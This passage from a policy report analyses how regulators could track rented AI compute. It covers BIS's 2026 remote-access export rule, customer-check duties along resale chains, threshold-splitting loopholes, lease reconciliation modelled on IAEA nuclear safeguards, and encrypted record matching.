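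Sharing warning signs between companies would help them detect a customer that splits its use across several platforms. The agencies want model developers, cloud companies and services that combine several models to compare suspicious activity. Anthropic says that information from industry partners helped it identify some of the campaigns. Sharing details of suspect accounts intrudes less on privacy than pooling every customer's usage totals, but a mistaken warning could make an honest customer lose access to several services at once.

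All of this requires developers to know more about their users. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and a commenter quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude to train their* took this as evidence that Anthropic can identify its users fairly easily. Anthropic wants developers to keep some usage data to detect misuse, and says state-linked users evaded its controls partly by abusing zero-retention arrangements. Yet a law firm or hospital may have good reasons to want zero retention. The forwarded Kimi and DeepSeek requests contained names, email addresses and company secrets, so a developer could learn such details about people who never chose to be its customers.

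Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said it would be very hard to end resale completely but that slowing it was worth the effort, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*. Slowing resale may be enough to raise a rival's costs. But for a model that could do serious damage in a single session, a short list of vetted users offers much more protection than software that detects suspicious accounts after they have sent thousands of requests.

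### Records of copies and resellers

For weights, the equivalent of an identity check is a custody record. It would list each copy's location, the company that hosts it, the people who can open it and the date it is deleted. If the developer keeps the record and the host confirms each entry, neither can assume that the other has reported the copy. This would be manageable for a closed model with a few dozen hosting sites, and it would intrude on few people, mainly staff and contractors.

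The register would not include stolen copies. It needs to cover access as well as files. The group that reportedly gained access to Mythos seems to have used the model without copying it, so a register of copies could have stayed accurate throughout. A useful record would have to show which contractors had active credentials and when each person's access should end.

Developers can write audit rights into their contracts with authorised resellers. An auditor could then compare a reseller's customer list with the requests the reseller passed on, and check that customers were getting the right model. Zhang and colleagues recommend at least 24 fingerprinting questions, with some repeated daily or every few thousand requests because a reseller can switch models after passing a test. They also suggest that developers reduce demand for unofficial access through academic prices, sponsored research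 access and collaborations in which a co-author in a supported country runs the queries.

Cheaper official access would help the students and professors, but not a company that wants Claude's answers to train a competing model. Audit rights wouldn't cover that company's supplier either, because a developer has no contract with such a reseller and may not be able to find out who runs it. Of the 17 resellers in the study, 15 were run by individuals who gave no clear identity, only one had a valid company registration, and four had closed before the researchers wrote up their results.

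## How far down a chain of resale can a duty reach?

A chip seller has a contract with the data centre that buys its chips, but usually none with the companies that rent computing power there. People disagree about whether the law can make the seller find out who those companies are. Some argue that it can, because a government can forbid the sale until the seller has an answer. Others argue that the seller knows only its own customer and can only pass on what that customer says about the renters, which may itself come from a reseller.

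BIS previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export controls because the provider ships nothing to the user, as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In November 2026 the bureau changed its position with an interim final rule, which binds companies while officials are still collecting comments. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and the comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

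BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to some foreign data centres because of who rents capacity there. The seller needs one if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary is therefore covered, as it already was under the rules on buying chips.

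### What counts toward 12 million

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them stay just below the threshold and 758 exceed it. The National Law Review puts the equivalent for newer hardware at 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or four racks of its GB300 system. This is a small amount of compute by frontier AI standards. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. The limit is also less than half of what the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let an exporter send each customer every year without a licence.

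The threshold measures capacity, not the total computing done. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a month seems to exceed it, while one that rents 700 for three years does not, though the second could do about thirty times as much computing.

Linked data centres count as one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole, and a digital link is enough. An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's 800 H100s evenly between two buildings if it runs them as a single pool.

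A customer can still split its use among unrelated operators. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s at each of three unlinked sites. Each site supplies 11.1 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but the total is 33.2 million. At 40% utilisation, the 2,100 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in under five months. If the developer trained one model across all three sites, BIS might argue that the developer had linked them through the shared workload. But the operators and their suppliers might not know about the other sites.

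An older control makes this kind of splitting harder. Since 2023, sellers have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for" a covered company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's new statement that this requirement always covered chips for a data centre where such a company was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of the total compute. The two tests cover different arrangements, as shown by these examples with a single Chinese tenant.

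| H100s at the site | Rented by the tenant | TPP rented | Over 12 million? | Over half the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 250 | 4.0 million | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 700 | 11.1 million | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 700 | 11.1 million | No | No |
| 2,000 | 800 | 12.7 million | Yes | No |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 158 million | Yes | No |

To stay below both limits, a tenant with 700 H100s needs a site with at least 1,400. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s, so a developer renting 700 at each site would need about 47 such sites, all unlinked. The developer probably could not arrange this quietly, or train a frontier model well across so many sites. The gap is much easier to use for a run of 10²⁵ operations.

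The older test sets its threshold at half of a site's "total compute", but BIS's phrase could mean either all of the site's chips or only those in use. Suppose a site has 1,000 chips, of which a Chinese tenant rents 300, other customers rent 200 and nobody rents the remaining 500. The Chinese tenant has 30% of the capacity but 60% of the chips in use. The test also refers to a single company, so three unrelated Chinese tenants with 30% each could use 90% of a site without any of them being its primary user.

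The 12 million TPP threshold may treat those three tenants differently. According to WilmerHale, BIS counts the access that companies within the rule's scope receive at a site, which suggests one total for all of them. Holland & Knight also describes the recipients in the plural. But BIS's preamble refers to access for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in another, so it remains unclear whether companies are counted together. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s at the same site, each has 7.9 million TPP and together they have 15.8 million. A cautious operator should add them up, because counting each company separately would let a site serve any number of Chinese companies that each stayed just below the limit.

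Adding up customers' rights can count the same chips twice, however. Suppose a site has 700 H100s, and two Chinese customers each have the right to use up to 400 when those chips are free. Together their rights cover 800 chips, or 12.7 million TPP, but the whole site has only 11.1 million. Aggregate TPP is a sum over chips, so the operator should count each chip once. This site therefore can't exceed the threshold on its own.

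### What each company in the chain has to know

A seller that wants to show it lacked knowledge must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer (KYC) checks and be able to give it to BIS. The National Law Review explains that the checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller can overcome this presumption only by resolving the doubt before shipping.

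Ignorance is therefore a much weaker defence than it would have been under the 2024 proposal for American cloud providers. A chip seller now has a reason to stop the sale if a foreign data centre can't identify its customers.

Suppose an American company sells servers to a Malaysian data centre, which rents 1,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore. The reseller rents all of them to the local subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker. BIS covers "direct or indirect access", so the reseller's presence doesn't make the arrangement lawful. If the American company knows about the subsidiary, it needs a licence.

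But it may not have to find out, because the KYC duty concerns the data centre's customers, and here the only customer is the reseller. If Singaporeans own the reseller, the file will show no cause for concern. The National Law Review describes the seller's duty as two layers deep, so it reaches the reseller but not the carmaker's subsidiary.

The duty can also be read more strictly. The data centre must provide enough information to verify compliance, and compliance includes not supplying a Chinese company through a reseller. A data centre that can't say who is using 1,000 of its chips has arguably not provided enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises that suppliers and operators may need to see who their customers' customers are. BIS could settle the matter in the final rule by saying whether a reseller's customers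 count as the data centre's.

In the meantime, companies will probably pass the duty down the chain by contract. A data centre can refuse to rent to a reseller unless the reseller names its customers and their owners and puts the same terms in its own contracts. Each company then has to check only the one below it. This is manageable for honest companies, but if the subsidiary hides its Chinese parent, the reseller, the data centre and the seller may all pass on the false information in good faith.

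The seller may also receive two reports of the same chips. Suppose the reseller supplies 400 of the data centre's H100s to a Chinese customer, and also buys servers from the same American seller for a linked site of its own. The data centre reports the 400 chips as going to a Chinese company through the reseller, and the reseller reports them again. If the seller adds the two reports, it gets 12.7 million TPP and concludes that it needs a licence, when the true total is 6.3 million. It can avoid this by asking each company where the chips are as well as how many it supplies.

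BIS can also provide the missing knowledge. According to WilmerHale, the rule allows BIS to notify a company that it needs a licence to send specified items to certain persons or destinations. If American officials learned who was renting from the Singapore reseller, they could notify the server seller. The seller would no longer have to trace the chain, but officials would have to discover the arrangement first.

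In some countries where the rental business grew, BIS relies less on what sellers know. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. Holland & Knight adds that a similar requirement covers the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only preapproved companies. Officials can therefore ask about a data centre's customers before the chips arrive, even if the seller has no suspicions.

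In the first five countries, recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from that licence if the seller files monthly reports. According to the National Law Review, the reports include the quantity and TPP of the chips, the companies in the transaction, their ultimate parents and any additional end users. BIS could use these reports to start a register, but they cover shipments, so a tenant that arrives after delivery need not appear in them. American companies operating abroad are not exempt from the 12 million TPP limit.

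### Customers that train or supply models

A permitted customer may rent chips for its own use and still do work for a Chinese company. According to the preamble, as quoted by Holland & Knight, the licence requirement extends to cases where the exporter has reason to know that a customer is training models for a covered company, taking part in such training or "providing SI models to" it. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies now use for AI under an executive order.

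The first two cases close a loophole. Without them, a Chinese company could get a model without renting chips itself by paying a Singapore developer to rent 5,000 H100s and train the model to the company's specifications.

Providing models is a much broader category. Suppose a French developer rents 5,000 H100s in Norway and a Chinese airline subscribes to its chatbot. If all 5,000 chips count as providing access for the airline, the total is 79 million TPP and the data centre's supplier needs a licence. If only the chips processing the airline's queries count, there may be two or three of them. The second reading seems more sensible for a service with many customers, since the threshold concerns compute supplied to or for a covered company. But it is hard to apply to training, because all 5,000 chips were used to train a model that then served every customer.

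The requirement also depends on what the exporter has reason to know about a developer's customers, and the developer may not know all of them. Claude reached users of Kimi and DeepSeek through fraudulent accounts in 2026, and the people behind those accounts took care to hide where the requests came from. A chip seller several contracts away would have been even less likely to find out.

### When the tenant arrives after the chips

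A data centre may sign a Chinese tenant after the seller has checked every customer and shipped the chips. BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the chips stay where they are. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the data centre's owner or operator, then has to obtain a licence. According to the National Law Review, sellers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient about this requirement and tell it to follow BIS's KYC guidance.

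A duty to apply when the use changes is better than a list of expected tenants that nobody updates. But the operator has to recognise the change and report it against its own commercial interest. The chips' owner, the operator and the reseller may also each assume that one of the others will apply. The companies should name the applicant in their contract, as partners in a joint training run should name the one that reports the total.

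For rentals that began before the rule, the data centre has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence. BIS warns that a data centre that continues without one may "face future export restrictions". The transition applies to data centres that supply a "significant" volume of compute. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't define "significant" here, though it appears to mean the 12 million TPP threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

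A duty that the United States enforces through the supply of chips is likely to be weakest after the chips have been delivered. The threat of future restrictions is serious for an operator that plans to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips, but it matters less to one that already has all the chips it wants and earns most of its income from Chinese customers. BIS may have legal powers against such a company, but would find it difficult to use them if the company is foreign and has no American assets.

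### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, could test how far these duties can reach. The Vanguard USA, relaying a TechCrunch report, writes that the US government has reportedly wanted to put the company on a special entity list. It also mentions an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed. Both claims are second-hand, and neither establishes that Megaspeed has been listed, smuggled chips, or rented them to a company that couldn't have bought them.

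Officials could investigate smuggling by using serial numbers to check whether chips were missing from Megaspeed's sites, but to investigate renting, they would need rental contracts, the tenants' ownership records and the amount of compute each tenant had. They would also have to decide whether renting to Chinese companies was unlawful at the time, which depends on BIS's disputed reading of the 2023 control.

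An entity listing would avoid much of this work. Sellers would need a licence to supply the named company, whoever its tenants were, so they wouldn't have to trace the chain beyond it. But a listing names only one company, and its owners may be able to set up another. The listing would also cut off any honest tenants that depended on the company for more capacity.

### Does BIS have the authority?

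The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. Critics doubt that this covers the service of renting out a chip that stays where it is. WilmerHale reports that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the agency restrict foreign adversaries' access to chips through cloud services, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. The bill has some support from both parties but has not become law.

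BIS can reply that it is still regulating chips. A seller needs a licence to ship hardware to a data centre, and the data centre's tenants are part of what the hardware is for, just as a missile programme would be. This argument is persuasive for new shipments but less so for installed chips, where BIS has to describe a new tenancy as a transfer. The 90-day requirement looks weakest because, as WilmerHale points out, BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift. A court could uphold the control on new shipments and still reject some of the duties on existing data centres.

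BIS's claim that the 2023 control already covered a data centre's main remote user is also weak, because its own earlier advice was that supplying computing capacity was outside export controls. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes how covered companies had been able to rent advanced chips in third countries, and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" such access. BIS says that companies in breach should report themselves, but a data centre that relied on the bureau's advice would have a reasonable argument against a penalty for past rentals.

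BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Companies still have to comply while the legal questions remain open.

### Data centres in the United States

A Chinese company that would trigger a licence requirement by renting 1,000 H100s in Malaysia might rent them in Texas instead. The National Law Review concludes that the rule doesn't cover chips installed in the United States, because they haven't been exported. This is an odd result for a rule meant to restrict what Chinese companies can do with American chips.

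The defence is that the US government has other ways to reach an American data centre. It can serve a warrant or subpoena on the operator and act against a customer without asking a foreign government for help. These powers are useful once officials have a suspect, but they don't require the operator to look for one. Commerce proposed identity checks in 2024 that would have done more, but it hasn't adopted them. Akin's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) notes that providers and resellers would have had to certify compliance every year.

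A reporting duty for American providers could also conflict with privacy law. SIIA (2024), a software industry body, objected that the Stored Communications Act bars cloud providers from disclosing customer records without legal process unless an exception applies. It argued that these records include the names, addresses and payment details that Commerce wanted about foreign customers training AI models. SIIA's members have an interest in avoiding the duty, but the objection is specific enough that Commerce would need to answer it. Congress could remove the conflict by legislating an exception.

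### The burden on foreign operators

Foreign data centres have to collect information for the US government, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle them to it. For example, an operator may not be able to demand the name of a tenant's owner halfway through a five-year lease. Local privacy law may also prevent it from giving customer records to an American supplier. BIS treats an operator that can't answer much like one that refuses, so a data centre could lose its supply of chips for obeying local law.

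Heim and colleagues found that cloud providers already collect much of this information for billing and fraud prevention. A seller can also resolve its doubts before shipping, perhaps with help from an auditor who sees the customer list but passes on only the result. A site with fewer than 758 H100s can't exceed the 12 million TPP threshold unless it is linked to other sites.

The burden on a larger site depends on whether its operator has to add up the chips rented by all covered customers. If each customer has a separate limit, the operator can concentrate on the few that rent 758 H100s or more. If the limit applies to the total, 95 Chinese customers renting one eight-chip server each would exceed it, with 760 chips between them. The operator would then have to check who owns even its small customers. A combined limit is harder to evade, but it also gives operators a reason to turn away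 any customer with a Chinese shareholder.

### Owners who don't appear in the file

Operators' checks will be only as reliable as the ownership records they use. Suppose a Chinese company sells 60% of its Singapore subsidiary to the manager and keeps the right to appoint the board. On paper, the subsidiary may no longer have a Chinese parent. BIS wants the checks to cover control as well as ownership, and the National Law Review quotes its aim of preventing avoidance through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". An operator that reads the shareholders' agreement should notice the board rights. If the subsidiary trains models for its former parent, the work is also "for" a covered company, regardless of who owns the shares.

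Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be taking a broad view of who counts as an ultimate parent. That view could go too far. A Chinese fund with 2% of a European software company is a direct or indirect owner in the ordinary sense, but nobody would call it the company's parent. The operator may have to record the stake without treating the European company as Chinese. If BIS doesn't explain the difference between an owner and a parent, some operators will probably refuse such customers to avoid the question.

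Nominee owners are harder to detect. If the Singapore manager secretly holds his 60% on behalf of the Chinese company, the share register will list him as the owner and the published accounts may agree. An operator could look for other signs, such as rent payments from the former parent, staff who still work for it, or a new company with no obvious business that wants hundreds of chips. These signs don't prove who is in control, but they would give the operator a reason to ask for bank records or refuse the lease. They would also make it hard for the operator to claim later that it had no reason to suspect anything.

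## Can the records of owners, lessees and users be reconciled?

Reconciliation means comparing separately kept records and explaining every difference between them. An operator's records show only its own side of a lease, even if it knows who really owns its tenant. The tenant keeps its own records, and may have sublet the chips to a company unknown to the operator. Reconciliation can work well for chips if both sides report every lease. But it only detects disagreements, so it will miss a false report that both companies agree on.

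### A balance for chips

For any company at any moment,

capacity used = capacity owned − capacity leased out + capacity leased in.

"Used" here includes idle chips that the company could switch on. Across all companies, each lease appears once as leased out and once as leased in. The two terms cancel, so the total number of chips used must equal the total owned, however many times companies sublet them.

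For example, company A owns 100,000 chips and leases 30,000 of them to company B. B owns another 20,000 chips and sublets 10,000 of the leased ones to company C, which owns none.

| Company | Owned | Leased out | Leased in | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 70,000 |
| B | 20,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 120,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 120,000 |

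If a regulator asked A, B and C for all the chips each owned or rented, honest answers would be 100,000, 50,000 and 10,000. The total of 160,000 is 40,000 too high, because the 30,000 chips B leases are also counted under A, and the 10,000 that C uses are counted under all three. If the regulator asked only for chips that a company both owned and used, honest answers would be 70,000, 20,000 and zero. That total of 90,000 leaves out the 30,000 chips A leased to B.

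The balance works only if everyone uses the same unit. It is safer to keep a separate balance for each chip model and convert the totals to H100-equivalents afterwards.

### Which errors show up

Suppose C doesn't report its lease. The companies now report 40,000 chips leased out but only 30,000 leased in, and 120,000 owned but only 110,000 in use. B's report names C as the lessee, so the regulator knows whom to ask, but it doesn't yet know which company is wrong, since B may have invented the lease to hide its own use of the chips.

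Officials have to compare the two sides' reports of each lease, because errors can cancel out in the totals. If C omits the 10,000 chips it rents and B overstates what it rents from A by 10,000, the totals for leases out and leases in are both 40,000, even though the two sides' reports differ for both leases.

Even that would miss chips leased to two companies at once. B might lease the same 10,000 chips to C and to a fourth company, D. C and D would each report leasing 10,000 chips, B would report leasing out 20,000, and every pair of reports would agree. B's total would still add up, because its own use would appear to be 30,000 chips instead of 40,000. Officials could detect this only if each lease listed its specific chips and they found the same chips in two leases for the same hours.

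An omission is much harder to find when both sides have agreed on it. If B and C both leave out the sublease, B reports 50,000 chips in use and C reports none. Reported leases out and leases in still match at 30,000, and the total in use is still 120,000. That total is correct, but the records no longer show C, which may be a company barred from renting the chips. A can't help because it dealt only with B, and an inspector visiting the sites would find every chip in place.

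Officials would need evidence from outside the register to find C. They might discover payments from C to B, hear from an employee, or notice that C had released a model too large for the hardware it reported.

### What a lease record needs

A matching system needs the same details from both sides. Here is how B's sublease to C might look.

| Field | Example | Error it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
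| Chips or cluster | A named cluster with a list of 10,000 serial numbers | Letting the same chips twice |
| Start and end | Midnight on 1 March to midnight on 1 June, universal time | Two tenants claiming the same day |
| Both parties | B and C, with company registration numbers | One company appearing under two names |
| Right to sublet | None without a new record | A further tenant that nobody reports |
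| End user | C, for training its own model | Mistaking a reseller for a user |
| Responsible party | C enters the chips in its total and B confirms the lease | Both parties counting the chips, or neither |

Another useful field would be the number of the lease from which B got the chips. Officials could then trace C's chips back to A, and a computer could reject a sublease that was larger than the original lease or outlasted it.

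As with wholesalers and resellers, both parties should file the record, but only one should add the chips to its total. This should usually be the end user, because it knows when it is using the chips. If C is in a country where the regulator has no power, B may have to take responsibility for counting them, with C still named as the user.

The end user in a lease record should be the last company that controls the machines, even if it has a million customers of its own.

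Records of the same lease can disagree because the parties are in different time zones. If a lease ends "on 31 December", an owner in California and a lessee in Singapore who each use local time will record end times 16 hours apart. For 10,000 chips, that is a discrepancy of 160,000 chip-hours, even if both report honestly.

Lists of serial numbers also go out of date. A would replace about 135 of the 30,000 chips it leases to B each year if its replacement rate matched the 0.45% a year observed at one American supercomputing centre. Cloud providers may also move a customer to different machines when one fails. The parties can keep a log of replacements for a large reserved cluster, but when a customer rents a few chips at a time from a shared pool, the provider's allocation log is probably the only record of which chips the customer had.

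### How nuclear inspectors match records

Nuclear inspectors have been reconciling records like these for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets out the method. Inspectors treat each plant as one or more "material balance areas". For each area they calculate

material unaccounted for = beginning stock + increases − decreases − ending stock.

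For items that people can count, such as fuel assemblies, the result should be zero, and inspectors investigate any other figure. For powders and liquids, they expect a difference because no measurement is exact. The IAEA puts the expected uncertainty for a plutonium reprocessing plant at 1%, or about 10 kilograms for a balance of 1,000 kilograms. It considers 8 kilograms potentially enough for a bomb.

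Both parties can count chips and chip-hours exactly, as they could nuclear fuel assemblies. Totals in FLOP are less certain, like quantities of nuclear powder, because they depend on an estimate of how fully the chips were used. A regulator should therefore reconcile chip-hours first and then convert them to FLOP. If it reconciled FLOP directly, it could mistake a missing lease for a disagreement about utilisation.

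The IAEA also compares both ends of each transfer. If the shipper reports 100 kilograms of uranium oxide in a drum and the receiver measures 95, somebody has to explain the difference. States report changes in stock within 30 days of the end of the month, naming the batch, the date, the sender and the recipient. The IAEA matches shipments with receipts and writes to governments twice a year with the results and any questions. If nobody can explain a discrepancy, the IAEA may conclude that material is missing.

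Three details of this system would be useful for compute. First, each report records whether its figure comes from a new measurement or from someone else's. A lessee who copies the number of chips from the lessor's invoice adds almost no evidence, and the lease record could show that the number was copied.

The IAEA also has a rule against splitting exports to avoid notification. A state must give advance notice of an export of nuclear material above one "effective kilogram", a unit that weights material by type and enrichment. The same applies to smaller shipments to one country that together exceed that amount within three months. A compute register could likewise add up a customer's leases over three months, though this would miss a customer who leases under several names.

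The third detail is that when material leaves a country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, IAEA safeguards there end once the recipient state has taken responsibility for it. If compute leases worked this way, B would remain responsible for the chips until C confirmed that its lease had begun, so there would be no period in which each could say the other was responsible.

### Inspecting two places at once

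False records can also pass an inspection if a company borrows what is missing. A plant that has diverted 20 fuel assemblies could borrow 20 from a neighbour while inspectors are there, then return them before the neighbour's own inspection, so the inspectors would count the same assemblies twice. To prevent this, the IAEA inspects several facilities at the same time or within a short period.

Moving thousands of servers between sites would take a lot of work, and genuine serial numbers would appear twice. But an operator that leases out capacity can show the same chips to two auditors without moving anything. B could give C's auditor access to 10,000 chips on Monday and give D's auditor access to the same chips on Thursday. Both auditors would confirm that their client had 10,000 chips. If they connected at the same time and asked each chip for a signed reply, B would need 20,000 chips to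 satisfy them both.

At fuel fabrication plants, the IAEA can use random inspections at short notice. The operator sends up-to-date figures, often daily, to a secure electronic mailbox before it knows which days inspectors may come to check them. A cloud company could send its list of tenants and machines to a similar mailbox every hour, and an auditor could pick an hour at random and check the list while the tenants were still connected.

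### Computing time leaves nothing to weigh

An auditor who wants to see who has the machines must look during the lease or rely afterwards on logs kept at the time. An inspector who doubts a figure for plutonium can measure the plutonium again, but a past hour of computing can't be remeasured, and the chip is much the same whether A, B or C used it.

Short leases are hard to verify with occasional checks. The IAEA's *Nuclear Verification* reports 14,066 days of field verification in 2022 across 1,353 facilities and other locations, or about ten days each. If auditors checked a data centre at ten random moments in a year, they would have a 32% chance of catching a false entry that lasted two weeks, and they would need 77 checks for a 95% chance. With ten checks, their chance of catching a false entry that lasted one hour would be about one in 900.

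Hourly resale also creates many records. A provider with 10,000 chips in eight-chip servers has 1,250 servers. If each server had a new tenant every hour, there would be nearly 11 million leases a year. Software can match that many, but officials can't investigate the odd ones by hand. They could ask for individual records only for leases above a certain size and accept totals for the rest. A customer trying to stay hidden would then rent below that size, so the register should at least add up small leases under each customer's name.

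National borders also make the records harder to reconcile. A drum of uranium is in one country, whose government accounts for it, whereas the owner of the chips, the chips themselves and the tenant can be in three countries. The tenant can also change without anything passing through customs. The governments would have to agree which of them counts the chips in its total, just as the companies must.

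The nuclear system also shows the danger of relying on declarations. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA's early approach, based on routine inspections of facilities, contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency has since tried to verify that a state's declaration is complete as well as correct, using satellite images, trade records and other outside information. Reconciling leases would not reveal a data centre that nobody had declared.

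Even declared chips may have some hours that their operator can't account for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and others verify the entries. The data centre then has to show that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to carry out a prohibited training run.

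Even a small share of unaccounted chip-hours could hide a large training run. If the 120,000 chips in the three-company example were H100s, they would provide 259 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the companies accounted for 98% of those hours, about 5.2 million would remain. At 40% utilisation, the chips could perform 7.4 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, nearly three-quarters of the EU's threshold. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ operations, the companies would have to account for more than 99.7% of the hours.

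For a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, by contrast, the three companies could leave a quarter of their hours unexplained and still show that those hours were too few for such a run. Reconciliation is therefore much better at ruling out a frontier training run than a modest one. But the calculation covers only these chips, and a developer could combine unexplained hours from several unrelated operators.

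### Matching records without exposing customers

Cloud companies would be reluctant to put their leases in a shared file because rivals could use it to approach their customers. A cryptographic method called private set intersection might help, since it lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest.

In one common version, each company turns every entry on its list into a large number, scrambles it with a secret key and sends the result to the other company, which scrambles it again with its own key. The order of scrambling makes no difference, so an entry on both lists ends up as the same doubly scrambled number. Neither company can unscramble the other's remaining entries. Converting the entries into codes with a standard formula would be much less secure. Serial numbers follow patterns and the number of large AI developers is limited,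 so a rival could run every plausible entry through the formula and look for matches.

The companies can find double counts without including customers in their entries. Each entry can combine a chip's serial number with an hour in which the company claims to have used that chip. If A and B both claimed the 30,000 leased chips as their own use, the system would report 30,000 matches for every hour. An auditor could then ask to see that one lease.

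Finding a customer who splits work between providers takes more disclosure. The providers have to match customer names or registration numbers and then add up the usage attached to them. *Labeled Delegated PSI and its Applications in the Public Sector* (2025) describes how public agencies can match entries that have data attached, with an outside party doing some of the work. Nobody seems to have applied the method to compute leases. The paper cites research on matching lists of a billion entries. Hourly records for 120,000 chips would reach that size in a little under a year, so providers would probably have to match them in smaller batches.

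*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the possibility of giving a regulator reliable information about compliance, perhaps a single yes or no, and no other data. If the rule set a compute threshold, the regulator would learn only that some customer had passed it, and could then use its legal powers to ask which one.

However, encryption doesn't ensure that the entries are true. A provider could leave a customer off its list, and B and C could both omit their sublease as easily as they could from an ordinary register. A provider might also add false names. If Google listed a developer it had never served and got a match with Amazon, it would learn that the developer was Amazon's customer. An auditor would have to compare each list with invoices before the matching began, and only the regulator should see the matches.

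The entries must also be identical to match. "C Ltd" would not match "C Limited", nor would a company match its subsidiary. People can often resolve such differences by reading the records, but the encryption is meant to prevent that. Registration numbers would help with differences in spelling, but not with subsidiaries. Heim and colleagues list privacy-preserving verification among the unsolved technical problems.

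### Who could keep the records?

Parts of a system for reconciling compute already exist, but mostly for other purposes.

| Element | Status |
|---|---|
| Matching both sides' reports of a transfer | In use for nuclear material |
| Simultaneous and random inspections | In use for nuclear material |
| Cloud providers' billing and allocation logs | In use, kept by each provider for itself |
| Exporters' records of data centres' customer checks | Required under BIS's rule of November 2026 |
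| Signed replies from chips | Prototype tested on H100s to verify location |
| Central register of chips | Proposed |
| Twice-yearly audits of compute supplied to customers | Proposed |
| Matched register of leases | Proposed, with no known pilot |
| Encrypted matching of compute records | Proposed, with related research for public agencies |

Under BIS's new rule, each chip supplier will keep its own file on a data centre's customers, but those customers won't file anything that BIS could compare with it.

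The files may define a covered customer differently. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes customers located or headquartered in China and other embargoed countries, or owned or controlled from there, which is broader than the headquarters test in the National Law Review's summary. Two suppliers that followed different summaries could classify the same tenant differently, creating a discrepancy between their files that is unrelated to the chips.

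BIS is the obvious body to keep an American register because it already holds export licences and shipment records. Avellar and Grunewald propose an online platform that would automatically compare these with companies' reports on their customers and flag missing, duplicate or mismatched entries. The platform could naturally be extended to cover leases. But BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and the researchers doubt that even the $450 million requested for 2027 would fully meet its needs. Foreign lessees may also refuse to report to BIS, which would then have only the lessor's record of the lease.

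Independent auditors could do much of the reconciliation and keep customer names out of government files. They could also check contracts and bank payments, which would give them a better chance of noticing something both parties had agreed to leave out of their records. No system for accrediting these auditors exists yet, and a company that chose and paid its own auditor could look for a lenient one. If an owner and a lessee used different auditors, somebody would still need to match the two reports.

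An international body would be best placed to match leases across borders. Governments can accept a great deal of outside checking under treaties, and the IAEA had agreements in force with 189 states in 2022, but no such treaty exists for compute. An international body would also depend on what governments sent it. The IAEA says in its guide to providing information that the quality and timeliness of states' declarations significantly affect how efficiently it can work.

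The most practical start would be a national register limited to large leases, with auditors checking a sample of entries against contracts and payments. Governments could use a common format and exchange only the leases that crossed their borders. If A were in the United States and B in Singapore, the Singaporean authorities could confirm B's lease from A without giving the US government a list of B's other customers. The Singaporean authorities would have to share more if C turned out to be a company the United States had barred.

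## Can the computation itself be checked?

A lease record can show that a company had 10,000 chips for three months, but not what it did with them. If the company and its provider both describe a training run as a chatbot service, their records will match. Rahman and Tajdari argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) that registering chips and checking where they are is not enough unless the regulator also understands what the chips are doing. On this view, only evidence of the computation can settle a disputed count.

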